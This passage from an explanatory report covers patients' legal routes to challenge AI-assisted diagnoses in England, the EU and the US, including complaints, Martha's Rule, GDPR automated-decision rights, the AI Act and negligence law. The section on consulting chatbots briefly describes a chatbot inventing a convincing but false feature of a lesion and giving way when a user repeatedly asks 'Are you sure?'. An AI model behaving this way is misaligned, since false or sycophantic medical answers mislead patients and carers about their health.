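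The ombudsman is the only one of these bodies with strong powers to examine the tool's role in the decision. It can require anyone with relevant information to supply it, which should include the manufacturer. It might not use that power for a single skin photograph, and it would need technical expertise as well as clinical advice to understand the documents. Its recommendations are not legally binding, though NHS organisations usually accept them, and it cannot examine Joan or refer her to anybody. Helen would be asking it to establish what went wrong months after the question that worried her most had been settled.

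### Martha's Rule

Patients in hospital have a much faster route. Martha Mills was 13 when she died of sepsis in 2021, after doctors at King's College Hospital in London failed to move her to intensive care. Her parents had told staff they were worried. A coroner found that she would probably have survived if the hospital had moved her sooner, and her parents campaigned for families to be able to call in a different team.

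Martha's Rule has three parts. Staff ask patients or their families every day whether the patient is getting better or worse. Any member of staff can ask a different team for an urgent review. Patients, families and carers can do the same at any hour, usually by ringing a number displayed on the ward. The call goes to a team such as critical care outreach, whose nurses and doctors specialise in deteriorating patients. Every acute hospital in England had joined the scheme by September 2025.

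NHS England counted 4,906 calls between September 2024 and June 2025, which led to 241 potentially life-saving interventions, or about one for every 20 calls. Hospitals themselves judged which interventions were potentially life-saving, and some patients might have received the same treatment a few hours later without the call. Even if only a quarter of the interventions depended on the call, there would be about one for every 80 calls, which seems enough to justify visits that are a hospital outreach team's job.

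The rule would also help when an AI tool is misleading, although it was not written for AI. Suppose Joan were in hospital with an infection, and software that predicts deterioration rated her as stable while Helen found her newly confused. Helen could ring the number without knowing that the software existed. The outreach team would examine Joan and could move her to intensive care whatever the software showed. Nobody would have to explain the model first, and trained staff, rather than Helen, would have to work out what was wrong.

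The rule would not help with the patch on Joan's leg, because it covers people in hospital whose condition is getting worse, not patients at GP practices. It doesn't provide a general second opinion on a diagnosis or require the hospital to find out whether software contributed to the problem. Unless somebody records the output and reports it, the tool could give a wrong result for the next patient too.

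England's nearest equivalent in general practice is Jess's Rule, introduced in September 2025 after the death of Jessica Brady, a 27-year-old whose cancer went undiagnosed despite repeated contact with her GP practice. Under the rule, GPs should think again when a patient has come back three times with the same or worsening symptoms and still has no convincing diagnosis. This is useful, but a patient reassured by a tool may never make even a second appointment. For skin tools, a better trigger would be any report that a patch of skin the tool had cleared has changed.

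### Speaking for somebody else

Joan can make her own decisions, so Helen needs her permission to see her records or complain on her behalf. Joan can give it by telling the practice, which should record what Helen may see and discuss. A signed note helps, especially for a formal complaint. Being Joan's daughter or next of kin does not give Helen this authority.

Helen doesn't need her mother Joan's permission to give the practice information. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, advises them not to use confidentiality as a reason for refusing to listen to relatives. If a receptionist says the practice "can't discuss" Joan, Helen can answer that she only wants to report that the patch bled. The GP can take this into account without revealing anything about Joan, though the practice may tell Joan that her daughter called.

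Someone with parental responsibility can usually consent to care, ask for a second opinion and complain on a young child's behalf. Mothers have this responsibility automatically, but some fathers don't, and a grandparent who looks after a child every day may not have it either. Children under 16 can make a decision themselves if they understand it well enough, and 16- and 17-year-olds can normally consent to their own treatment. A parent who wants to challenge an AI tool's assessment of a teenager's skin may therefore need the teenager's agreement.

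The position changes again if Joan develops dementia. In England and Wales, the legal test is whether a person can make a particular decision at the time it is needed, so Joan might be able to agree to a photograph but be unable to weigh up surgery. If she lacked capacity for the decision, the clinician would have to act in her best interests and, where practicable and appropriate, consult Helen and anyone else who cares for her, though Helen could not veto the decision.

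Helen would have more authority under a lasting power of attorney for health and welfare. Joan would have to make it while she still had capacity, and Helen could use it only once the Office of the Public Guardian had registered it and Joan could no longer make the particular decision herself. A power of attorney for property and finances would not give Helen this authority. Without a health and welfare power, Helen could still complain on Joan's behalf if Joan lacked capacity, as long as Helen was acting in Joan's best interests.

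### Why people don't ask

All these routes take time. Helen has to ring the practice, write a message, arrange lifts and perhaps miss work. In a Health Foundation study, 55% of the public thought technology improved the quality of care, but only 40% did in households where the main earner was unemployed or in casual work (Digital Health News, *Support for NHS tech and AI is not evenly distributed, finds study*). People who lose pay when they visit the surgery may therefore have more doubts about the tools but less chance to act on those doubts.

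Many others don't question a decision because they defer to their doctors. In *Authoritarian Physicians and Patients' Fear of Being Labeled 'Difficult'* (2012), Frosch and colleagues ran focus groups with 48 primary care patients in the San Francisco Bay Area. Even these mostly well-off and educated people felt they had to defer to their doctors, and they feared worse care if a doctor found them difficult. The study is small, American and older than the tools discussed here. Software could easily make the problem worse, because Joan would now have to question both her GP's judgement and the result of a tool she has been told is accurate.

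The NHS Constitution promises that complaining will not harm a patient's care. This is hard for patients to believe when the only GP within ten miles will be reading the complaint. Practices could reduce their fear by treating "please look again" as an ordinary clinical request, so that patients don't have to complain to get an answer.

Patients who speak little English have to notice the problem, explain it and understand the reply through somebody else. The NHS should provide a professional interpreter, because a relative may leave out embarrassing details or soften a disagreement. A blind man living alone may have nobody to tell him that a patch of skin has changed, and a deaf woman cannot use a service that takes questions only by phone. NHS services in England must meet the information and communication needs of disabled people, which for a skin tool means sending the result, its limits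 and the contact details in a form the patient can use. Councils also arrange free advocates who help people make NHS complaints, but patients have to know about them.

A practice can remove some of these barriers before anyone has to complain. Under Martha's Rule, hospital staff must ask every day whether the patient is getting worse, which helps patients who would never have rung the number. Similarly, the nurse photographing Joan's patch could ask her whether it has grown or bled. This takes less effort than any of the six routes, and it also works for patients who have no one like Helen.

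### Bringing a chatbot's answer to the doctor

Many patients now consult AI themselves. In a March 2026 survey of 2,093 UK adults, King's College London found that about seven in ten had used a chatbot, and one in seven had used one for health advice instead of contacting a GP or NHS service. A quarter of this last group said they were waiting too long for the NHS (King's Health Partners, 2026), but that is only about 75 people, so the exact share is uncertain.

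Among people who had used AI for health advice, 59% said it had been good for their physical health. This is weak evidence that the advice was right, because people who have been wrongly reassured by a chatbot feel well served until their disease becomes apparent. A significant minority of those who had used a chatbot instead of the NHS said it had steered them away from professional care.

A chatbot's medical knowledge also doesn't show how well a patient will do with it. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios. Working alone, the language models identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group using their usual methods, such as a search engine. Participants often gave the models incomplete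 information. The models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions, but a chatbot, like Joan's skin tool, can't take bleeding into account if nobody reports it.

Suppose Helen uploads the photograph and the words "low risk" and asks whether her mother might have cancer. The chatbot could correctly reply that a growing, bleeding patch needs an examination, which the GP can confirm in a minute. It could also convincingly describe an irregular border that isn't there. Asking "Are you sure?" until it agrees with her would not show whether its answer was right. She should also think about her mother's privacy before sending medical pictures to a company outside the NHS.

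A GP who is handed the printout should ask Helen what worried her enough to seek advice, rather than dismiss the printout or argue with it line by line. Her answer will include the growth and the bleeding. Helen can make this easier by using the chatbot to prepare a short list of dates, changes and questions, leaving out its diagnosis.

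## Legal rights to an explanation and to human review

If Joan complains, her practice must reply, but NHS complaints rules don't entitle her to an explanation of what the software did or to a fresh decision by a person. Data protection law provides both rights, but mainly for decisions in which no person was meaningfully involved. Joan may not have these rights if her GP's glance at the patch counts as meaningful involvement.

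### Decisions based "solely" on automated processing

Suppose for now that Joan lives in Dublin, where the EU's GDPR applies. Whoever made the decision, she can ask the practice for a copy of her personal data, normally free and within a month. This should include the photograph and any score the practice has kept. She can also have mistakes in the data corrected.

Article 22 goes further by giving people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or "similarly significant" effects. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable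 safeguards. Separate articles entitle the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Guidance that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018 treats decisions affecting access to health services as significant, so losing a referral for possible cancer should qualify. Joan would find it harder to show that the decision was based "solely" on automated processing. Ankolekar points out that most clinical AI falls outside Article 22 because a clinician formally makes the decision. Human oversight, which is meant to protect patients, can therefore weaken their claim to an explanation.

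A reasonable argument for the limit is that a patient who sees a GP has less need of a special right to reach a human. The patient can question the GP, who has professional duties and can change her mind. But this holds only if the GP did more than repeat the tool's output, and in the experiments on automation bias, clinicians often followed a tool when it was wrong. The 2018 guidance partly deals with this by requiring more than token human involvement. The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

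The GDPR gives health data extra protection. A solely automated decision can be based on them only if the patient has given explicit consent or the processing is necessary for substantial public interest under a suitable law. Hospitals commonly rely on a separate GDPR ground for using health data in diagnosis and treatment, but that ground is not sufficient for a solely automated decision. A Dublin hospital would therefore need a stronger legal basis to let software discharge patients on its own than to show the same output to a dermatologist.

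### When a score counts as a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay loans and sells the scores to banks. A woman identified as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked the agency what data it held about her, and it told her her score and roughly how it calculated scores. It would not disclose the factors or their weights, citing trade secrecy, and it argued that the banks made the lending decisions.

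The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that the score itself counted as an automated decision because the bank drew "strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The CJEU was also concerned about a gap in protection, because if only the bank's refusal counted, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't explain it without the necessary information.

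Helen could make the same argument about "low risk". If the GP almost never refers patients the tool has cleared, the tool's output has in practice determined the referral decision before the GP looks at the leg.

A high rate of agreement would not prove that the output was driving the GP's decisions, though. Cancer is rare among patients the tool clears, so a careful GP who ignored the tool might also send nearly all of them home. A better test would compare the GP's decisions with and without the output. If GPs referred 8% of patients with ordinary-looking patches when they didn't see a result, but 0.5% of similar patients when they saw "low risk", that would be good evidence that the output was driving the decisions, whether or not it was improving them. Few practices will have such figures, and patients can't easily produce them. As Verfassungsblog (2023) notes, the CJEU's conclusion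 that the score was a decision depended on a factual finding about how banks used it.

Joan's case also differs from OQ's in who holds the information. Her practice probably controls both the output and the decision, while the manufacturer processes the photograph on its behalf. She can therefore send her request to one organisation, so the gap in protection matters less. The ruling was about credit, and it is unsettled how far its reasoning extends to clinical scores. That reasoning fits a GP who follows the tool automatically much better than a radiologist who reads the whole scan.

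If the ruling does apply, it does more than give Joan an explanation, because the CJEU treats Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. A practice whose GPs deferred to the tool would therefore be acting unlawfully unless it had patients' explicit consent or a suitable law authorised the decisions. A court may hesitate to rule that way on a tool that helps patients overall, but a practice could avoid the problem by ensuring that its GPs actually check the tool's output.

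### What the organisation has to explain

The next important ruling involved CK, an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The information the company then gave her suggested that her credit was very good, which contradicted the result it was supposed to explain and so was no use to her in challenging it.

The Vienna court asked an expert what information CK should receive. According to the CJEU, the expert said she should receive at least the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value she was given for each factor, and the ranges of data that would have received the same value. He also said she should receive a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

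In February 2025, the CJEU chose a more practical standard, under which the organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied in clear and accessible language. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* summarises this as requiring an explanation instead of disclosure of the algorithm. A formula alone would not be enough, because most people couldn't use it. The CJEU suggested it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

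This suits the form-based tool from the earlier example, because the practice could tell Joan that a record of growth would have led to a referral. It is harder to say how a photograph would have had to differ, but the practice could still explain that the software had no history to work with.

Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. An organisation that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must now inform a data protection authority or court, which will balance the interests involved, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). This arrangement is sensible for medical tools because an authority could see the manufacturer's documents without a competitor seeing them.

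The ruling has two serious limits for patients. It interprets a right that is guaranteed only for solely automated decisions, although the GDPR's wording ("at least in those cases") allows organisations to explain other decisions too. The process can also take years. OQ complained in October 2018 and the CJEU ruled in December 2023, while CK won her first case in October 2019 and was still trying to enforce it more than five years later. Because of these delays, someone with a bleeding patch needs to get an appointment first and ask about the logic afterwards.

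### How the UK changed the rules

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after Brexit. On 5 February 2026, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of that version with Articles 22A to 22D. UK courts may consider the two CJEU rulings but are not bound by them.

The lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox writes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the general approach to automated decisions has moved from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. For most kinds of data, organisations can now take significant decisions automatically without first meeting one of the old exceptions. The change does not apply to decisions taken before it took effect.

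Health data are the main exception to this relaxation, so the change is smaller in medicine than headlines suggest. A significant decision based even partly on health data still cannot be solely automated unless the patient has given explicit consent to all the processing behind it, or the decision is necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. In either case without consent, the processing must also be necessary for reasons of substantial public interest.

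An NHS hospital might argue that its legal powers to provide care authorise it to let software discharge patients, but it would still have to satisfy the public interest test. It could also rely on consent, but consent must be freely given, and a patient has no free choice if the alternative to the software is no assessment. A hospital that relies on consent therefore needs to offer a human assessment, which gives patients something close to a right to refuse the tool. They don't have this right when a clinician only uses the tool as an aid.

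If a significant decision is solely automated, the organisation must have safeguards that give the patient information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. The Act doesn't set a deadline for providing these safeguards, and it doesn't require the reviewer to be a doctor or to examine the patient, although a reviewer who knows nothing about skin is unlikely to provide a useful review. The government can make regulations that add safeguards or specify how and when organisations must provide them. For a suspected cancer, a time limit would be the most valuable addition.

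### What counts as meaningful human involvement

In the UK, a decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it requires anyone judging this to consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. Profiling includes the automated use of personal data to analyse or predict a person's health, so a tool that estimates Joan's risk of skin cancer seems to count as profiling.

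Joan's GP could point out that she looked at the patch herself and was free to refer Joan. Helen could reply that the GP looked for only a few seconds after reading the result, asked nothing about growth or bleeding, and wrote "AI low risk, reassured" in the record. The practice probably has the better argument, since the GP looked at the patch as well as the AI result. If she had approved the result from a list without opening the photograph, it would be hard to call her involvement meaningful.

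The practice would pay a price for winning this argument. To defeat Joan's claim to the safeguards, it would have to maintain that the GP made a real decision of her own, and Helen could then ask what the GP had considered. It could not easily turn round and blame the software in the complaint. (Who answers for a negligent decision is a separate matter.)

The Secretary of State can also make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, on what counts as meaningful involvement. These could help patients by excluding mass approvals, or harm them by accepting a single click as enough. Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* advises organisations to watch for such regulations. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, began consulting on updated guidance on 31 March 2026. For clinical tools, the guidance would be most useful if it covered what the clinician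 knew apart from the output and how much time she had.

A patient who thinks a provider has broken these rules can complain to it directly. Under a new statutory regime for data protection complaints, which began on 19 June 2026 (Travers Smith, *UK's data protection reforms take effect*), the provider must offer a way to complain, such as an online form, and acknowledge a complaint within 30 days. The patient can then go to the ICO, which can require the provider to comply with data protection law but will not decide whether a patch looks malignant.

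### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The AI Act does not depend on whether a decision is solely automated, so it could in principle fill the gap the GDPR leaves. It classes an AI system as high-risk in two main cases. The first is when the system is a product, or a safety component of a product, that is regulated by the EU laws in Annex I and needs an independent assessment. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* quotes this test from draft guidance. Medical devices come under Annex I, so this is the usual route for diagnostic tools. A device in a low risk class that its manufacturer can assess alone does not qualify this way. The second case is when the system's use is listed in Annex III, which includes hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits.

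Article 14 covers both groups. Manufacturers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. If the screen shows "low risk" without a score or a warning about missing history, Helen would have a decent argument that the design does not let the GP interpret the result properly.

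The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the healthcare provider's own duties. The provider must follow the tool's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose. If it has reason to think that using the tool as instructed may present a risk, it must tell the manufacturer and the authorities and suspend use.

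It must also keep any automatically generated logs that it controls for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the tool, and for at least six months. Six months is far too short for cancer screening and skin tools, because a missed tumour may take longer than that to become apparent. The "intended purpose" wording should lead hospitals to keep the logs for years, but a fixed period for diagnostic tools would be safer.

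None of these duties gives Joan a right to oversight of her own result. She could complain to the national authority that supervises AI products, which might investigate the tool or the provider without reviewing her case. But a provider that put an untrained receptionist in charge of approving results would be breaking a clear rule, which would help Joan in a complaint.

Like the Act's disclosure duties, these requirements do not apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* explains that the 2026 amendments removed machinery from the high-risk regime but kept medical devices in it. That may change, because the Commission's December 2025 proposal to reform the device rules would move medical devices to a part of Annex I where most of these duties would not apply directly.

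### The right to an explanation that omits most diagnostic tools

Article 86 appears to cover Joan's case. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, even if a person made the decision. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. For Joan, an honest explanation would reveal that the GP had relied on the tool and had not asked about bleeding.

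However, the text in the European Commission's *Article 86*, which includes the 2026 amendments, limits the right to an explanation to systems "listed in Annex III", apart from those used in critical infrastructure. AI tools that assess skin conditions or read mammograms are normally high-risk because they are medical devices under Annex I, so Article 86 does not entitle patients to an explanation of most AI-assisted diagnoses. It does cover AI-assisted decisions about welfare benefits.

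Ankolekar, for example, writes that the Act requires those who use high-risk systems to explain the resulting decisions to the people affected, and that this gives patients a legal basis for seeking explanations of medical recommendations. That is true of only a minority of medical uses. The duty in Article 26 to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system is limited in the same way, but the Commission's own summary of the article omits this. A patient who relied on the summary could easily think her hospital had to tell her about a diagnostic tool.

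Annex III covers some AI systems used in healthcare. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples, including software that ranks patients in an emergency department "without performing clinical assessment medical acts or diagnostic functions". A system that decides who is eligible for a screening invitation is also covered if a public authority uses it. A tool that only identifies people who may need preventive care isn't covered if its output doesn't affect their access to that care.

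This has the strange result that a patient whom software places tenth in an emergency queue on non-clinical grounds may be entitled to an explanation, while a patient sent home because of a diagnostic tool's output is not. Regulating devices through product law makes some sense, since that law already requires evidence of safety. But a patient can't learn from that evidence what part a device played in her own care.

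Combined systems might be treated differently. According to Osborne Clarke, a law firm, the Commission's draft guidelines would allow several AI systems within a larger one to count as a single system. If one module had a use listed in Annex III, the whole system would be high-risk. A patient could then argue that Article 86 also covers the diagnostic module of an emergency triage system. The argument is plausible, but it relies on guidelines that are still in draft and concern classification, not patients' rights.

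AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, argues that Article 86 matters only when the GDPR doesn't already give a right to an explanation. In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, the European consumer organisation, calls for explanations that let people challenge decisions effectively. But Article 86 itself doesn't require anyone to hear the challenge or reconsider the decision.

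Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but a patient probably cannot use it before 2 December 2027, because the Annex III classification of high-risk systems starts only then. The amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* postpones the chapter that classifies these systems, but not the chapter containing Article 86. Systems already on the market by 2 December 2027 will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Some emergency departments could therefore use an exempt triage system for years.

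### The United States

US federal law gives patients no general right to an explanation of an AI-assisted diagnosis or to human review of one. Under the federal health privacy rules, patients can see their medical records, normally within 30 days, and ask for corrections. Joan could therefore get the result if it is in her record, but not necessarily the software's internal score.

The most relevant federal rule is based on Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination. Rules finalised in 2024 apply the ban to "patient care decision support tools", which include AI and paper scoring charts. Since 1 May 2025, healthcare providers that receive federal health funding have had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

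This rule could protect patients who never learn that software was involved, but it is less suited to a skin tool that receives only a photograph. If such a tool missed cancers in people over 70 or in people with dark skin, the general ban on discrimination could still apply. But the duty to search for risky tools might not cover it, because nobody enters the patient's age or race. The rule also doesn't require the provider to tell patients what it found.

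In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the 2024 rules' provisions on gender identity, but not the provision on decision support tools. A patient who has reason to suspect discrimination, rather than an ordinary mistake, can complain to the health department's Office for Civil Rights, normally within 180 days.

Texas has gone further on disclosure. Since 1 September 2025, practitioners who use AI for diagnosis have had to tell the patient and review the records the AI creates. Since 1 January 2026, a second law has required providers to disclose AI used in a health service or treatment, normally by the day the treatment begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. They can make this disclosure to the patient's personal representative, which may help carers. Neither law gives patients a right to an explanation or a second decision. Patients cannot sue under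 the second law because only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

California's law covers messages to patients rather than diagnosis. Since 1 January 2025, clinics that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters have had to disclose this and explain how to contact a person. The requirement does not apply if a licensed professional reads and reviews the message first. If Joan received "low risk" in a standard text triggered by an image classifier, the law would probably not apply, because generative AI had not written the message. Still, telling patients how to contact a person is a good idea, and would be more immediately useful to Joan than an explanation of the algorithm.

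In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order itself can't repeal those laws, but lawsuits or an act of Congress might remove some of the duties they impose.

### Which rights apply in four common cases

How a provider uses a tool matters more to a patient's rights than how advanced the tool is. The law is least certain for tools that rank patients in a queue. A clinician eventually reads every scan and makes the diagnosis, but software alone may have determined who waits. The CJEU interprets "decision" broadly, so the term could cover this ranking. Whether the effect is significant depends on the illness, since an hour's delay is trivial for most skin lesions but can cause lasting disability after a stroke.

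In the table, "automated-decision rights" means the rights to get information about the decision and its logic, give one's views, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. The entries apply when the decision has a significant effect and the tool is a medical device, except where they refer to non-diagnostic triage. In all four cases, patients in the UK, the EU and the US can ask to see their records and to have errors corrected.

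| How the tool is used | UK | EU | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clinician considers a flag and examines the patient | No automated-decision rights | No automated-decision rights, unless the output effectively settles the decision, as in SCHUFA; no Article 86 explanation | Ban on discrimination; disclosure in Texas |
| A clinician approves the output unread | Probably full automated-decision rights; the provider needs explicit consent or a qualifying legal basis | Probably the same under the GDPR; no Article 86 explanation | Ban on discrimination; disclosure and review of AI-created records in Texas; in California, notice and a human contact if generative AI wrote an unreviewed message |
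| The tool clears the patient alone | Full automated-decision rights; the provider needs explicit consent or a qualifying legal basis | The same under the GDPR; no Article 86 explanation | The same as when a clinician approves unread, though a Texas practitioner could not skip the required review |
| The tool ranks the queue | Automated-decision rights if nobody meaningfully checks the order | Possibly the same under the GDPR; for non-diagnostic emergency triage, notice and an Article 86 explanation from December 2027, unless the system is exempt as an older one | Ban on discrimination; disclosure in Texas if the ranking counts as AI used in the patient's care |

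## Who answers for a wrong decision, and how one challenge can correct the tool

Suppose Helen's requests fail, and six months later a surgeon removes the patch and the laboratory finds a melanoma. Joan may now be due compensation, and the tool may still be judging patches like hers harmless. These are separate problems in English law, and a lawyer can settle the compensation claim without anybody investigating the tool.

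### Three possible defendants

Joan cannot sue the software, because it has no legal personality. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior judges, lawyers and industry figures, published a legal statement on who is liable instead, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, the statement finds that existing law can resolve most disputes without new legislation for AI. The statement is not law, though a court has relied on an earlier taskforce statement about cryptoassets.

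| Defendant | What it answers for | What Joan must prove | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GP | Her own judgement | Unreasonable care that made the outcome worse | A careful GP may reasonably have trusted the tool |
| Practice or hospital | Its staff's negligence, and how it chose the tool and trained people to use it | The same, or careless preparation | The evidence is in its own files |
| Manufacturer | A defective product, or careless design | A defect that caused harm, or carelessness | The strict liability rules may not cover software |

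A hospital also owes its patients a "non-delegable" duty, which it keeps even when someone else does the work. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) concludes that an NHS trust is therefore unlikely to escape liability by arguing that its AI tool was defective. Joan's GP practice would probably be in a similar position.

NHS Resolution, the body that handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, expects patients to sue the treating organisation far more often than the manufacturer. Its schemes cover negligence involving AI, even when an employee has used a tool without approval, but they don't cover the defence of criminal charges for gross negligence. The NHS can try to recover the money from the manufacturer, which is much easier if the contract provides for it. This helps Joan, because she can claim against one solvent defendant and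 doesn't have to pursue the manufacturer herself.

The Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims, warned in June 2026, however, that the law leaves the NHS and its staff "unfairly exposed", according to New Law Journal's *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI*. The society has an interest in the matter, and under NHS indemnity, Joan's GP would not normally pay damages herself. But the GP could still face a complaint, a regulatory investigation and years of worry over a fault in somebody else's software.

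### When a clinician follows a wrong output

A bad outcome does not prove negligence. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if she follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts as proper. In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords held that the practice must also have a logical basis, so a judge can reject it even if several experts defend it.

*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026), an Oxford analysis of how these tests apply, argues that a doctor who relies on a tool endorsed by a body such as NICE starts from a strong legal position. She loses that protection if she uses the tool outside its intended purpose, ignores a known weakness or disregards other evidence about the patient. NHS Resolution lists similar questions that lawyers may raise, including whether the clinician applied her own judgement and used the tool in line with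 her training and its regulatory approval.

Joan has a good case on this point. NICE's checklist would have led the GP to ask whether the patch had changed, and its growth and width alone would have justified an urgent referral. A court would expect the GP to explain departing from the guidance, and "AI low risk, reassured" is a poor explanation. The judge could find the GP negligent without deciding whether the model was any good.

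The case would be much harder if the GP had asked the right questions, Joan had forgotten the bleeding, and the patch had looked ordinary. If the tool was well tested and the GP used it as intended, she probably acted reasonably, so the claim against her would fail even though the output was wrong and Joan was harmed. Clyde & Co expect patients in this position to claim against the company that developed or supplied the tool.

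Joan must also show that the delay made a difference. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a GP wrongly told a man that a lump was harmless, and the delay reduced his estimated chance of cure from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords refused to compensate him for the lost chance, because he would probably not have been cured anyway. So if prompt treatment would have given Joan a 90% chance of cure and she now has 40%, she can argue that the delay probably cost her a cure. She can't argue this if her chance fell from 45% to 20%, but she could still claim for any extra surgery that an earlier referral would have avoided.

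This step can be harder when the clinician is alleged to have used the tool badly, because somebody has to work out what it would have returned with proper use. Clyde & Co warn that this may be difficult to reproduce. Helen's simpler complaint, that nobody asked about the bleeding, avoids this problem.

### When a clinician overrides a correct one

Now suppose the tool had flagged the patch, but the GP had decided it was a harmless age spot and sent Joan home. Berz argues that a doctor who rejects correct advice from an accurate tool is not necessarily negligent, because a duty to follow an output can arise only if the tool is lawful and suitable for the patient, a body such as NICE has endorsed it, and the clinician can understand in clinical terms why it produced that result. If all these conditions are met, the doctor may still depart from the advice, but only for a reason based on the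 patient or on a recognised limitation of the tool.

Berz gives two main reasons for not relying on accuracy alone. Average accuracy can hide poor results for a minority of patients, and a tool that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform the doctor treating the patient. The first reason is strong. The second is hard to reconcile with her own account of negligence, in which courts apply an objective standard partly to avoid measuring each defendant's ability. An unusually skilled dermatologist could fairly cite her expertise, but Joan's GP would gain nothing from a comparison with the average GP.

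The requirement for an explanation is also too strict for a flag. Berz suggests heat maps, LIME and SHAP as ways to meet it, but the experiments on explanations give little reason to think these would help a GP recognise when the tool is wrong. A GP doesn't need to know why a well-tested tool flagged a patch before she arranges for a dermatologist to look at it. It would be more reasonable to require an explanation before she starts a risky treatment based on the tool's output.

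The GP would have a weak defence if she argued that most flags are false alarms, unless she had some other reason to think Joan's risk was lower than other flagged patients'. In the earlier example of 10,000 GP patients, only 95 of the 2,075 flagged people had cancer, but that is 4.6%. NICE used a 3% risk as the basis for most of its advice on referring adults with suspected cancer.

Doctors could also be negligent for not using a tool. The taskforce gives the example of a radiologist who declines, without a logical reason, to use a system that is effective at finding tumours. Berz thinks a duty to use a tool requires regulatory approval, endorsement by a professional or official body, and enough information about the tool's scope and limits. She writes that doctors currently have no general duty to follow AI recommendations.

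### How mock jurors judge doctors who disagree with AI

Clinicians may fear liability more than these rules justify, and American experiments suggest one reason. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose patient was harmed. The AI system had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice. Participants judged doctors more favourably for accepting advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. When the system recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice in favour of standard care gave doctors no similar protection.

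In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) had 1,334 participants read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. For the brain bleed, 73% sided with the patient if an AI tool had found it, compared with 50% if the tool had missed it too. For the cancer, the figures were 79% and 64%. Participants sided against radiologists who had used no AI about as often as against those whose tool had agreed with them, so the tool's agreement offered little protection.

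In the brain-bleed case, fewer participants sided with the patient when they also learned how often the tool's flags were false alarms. A defence lawyer would want that figure in court, which is another reason for hospitals to keep the test results for each version of a tool.

A radiologist who knew these results would hesitate to dismiss a flag. That hesitation might save some patients and send others for needless tests, but it would not help Joan, whose GP needed to override an all-clear. Nobody is likely to sue a GP for referring a patient who turns out to be healthy. The danger is greater when the tool recommends a treatment, because a doctor who disagrees may feel safer complying, as some clinicians did in the Shared CAIRE simulations.

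Both experiments measured the judgements of lay people, so neither shows how often doctors change their decisions. They are also weak evidence about verdicts in England, where a judge decides clinical negligence cases without a jury and hears experts from both sides. A hospital can reduce the fear by promising to support staff who override a tool for a recorded clinical reason.

### Whether Joan should have known the risk

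A doctor may also be negligent for failing to tell a patient about a risk. In *Montgomery* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must tell patients about "material" risks, roughly those that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant. Berz argues that these can include a tool's known weakness. If the manufacturer had found that its tool missed more than half the cancers in people over 70, the GP might have had to tell Joan about this before relying on the tool.

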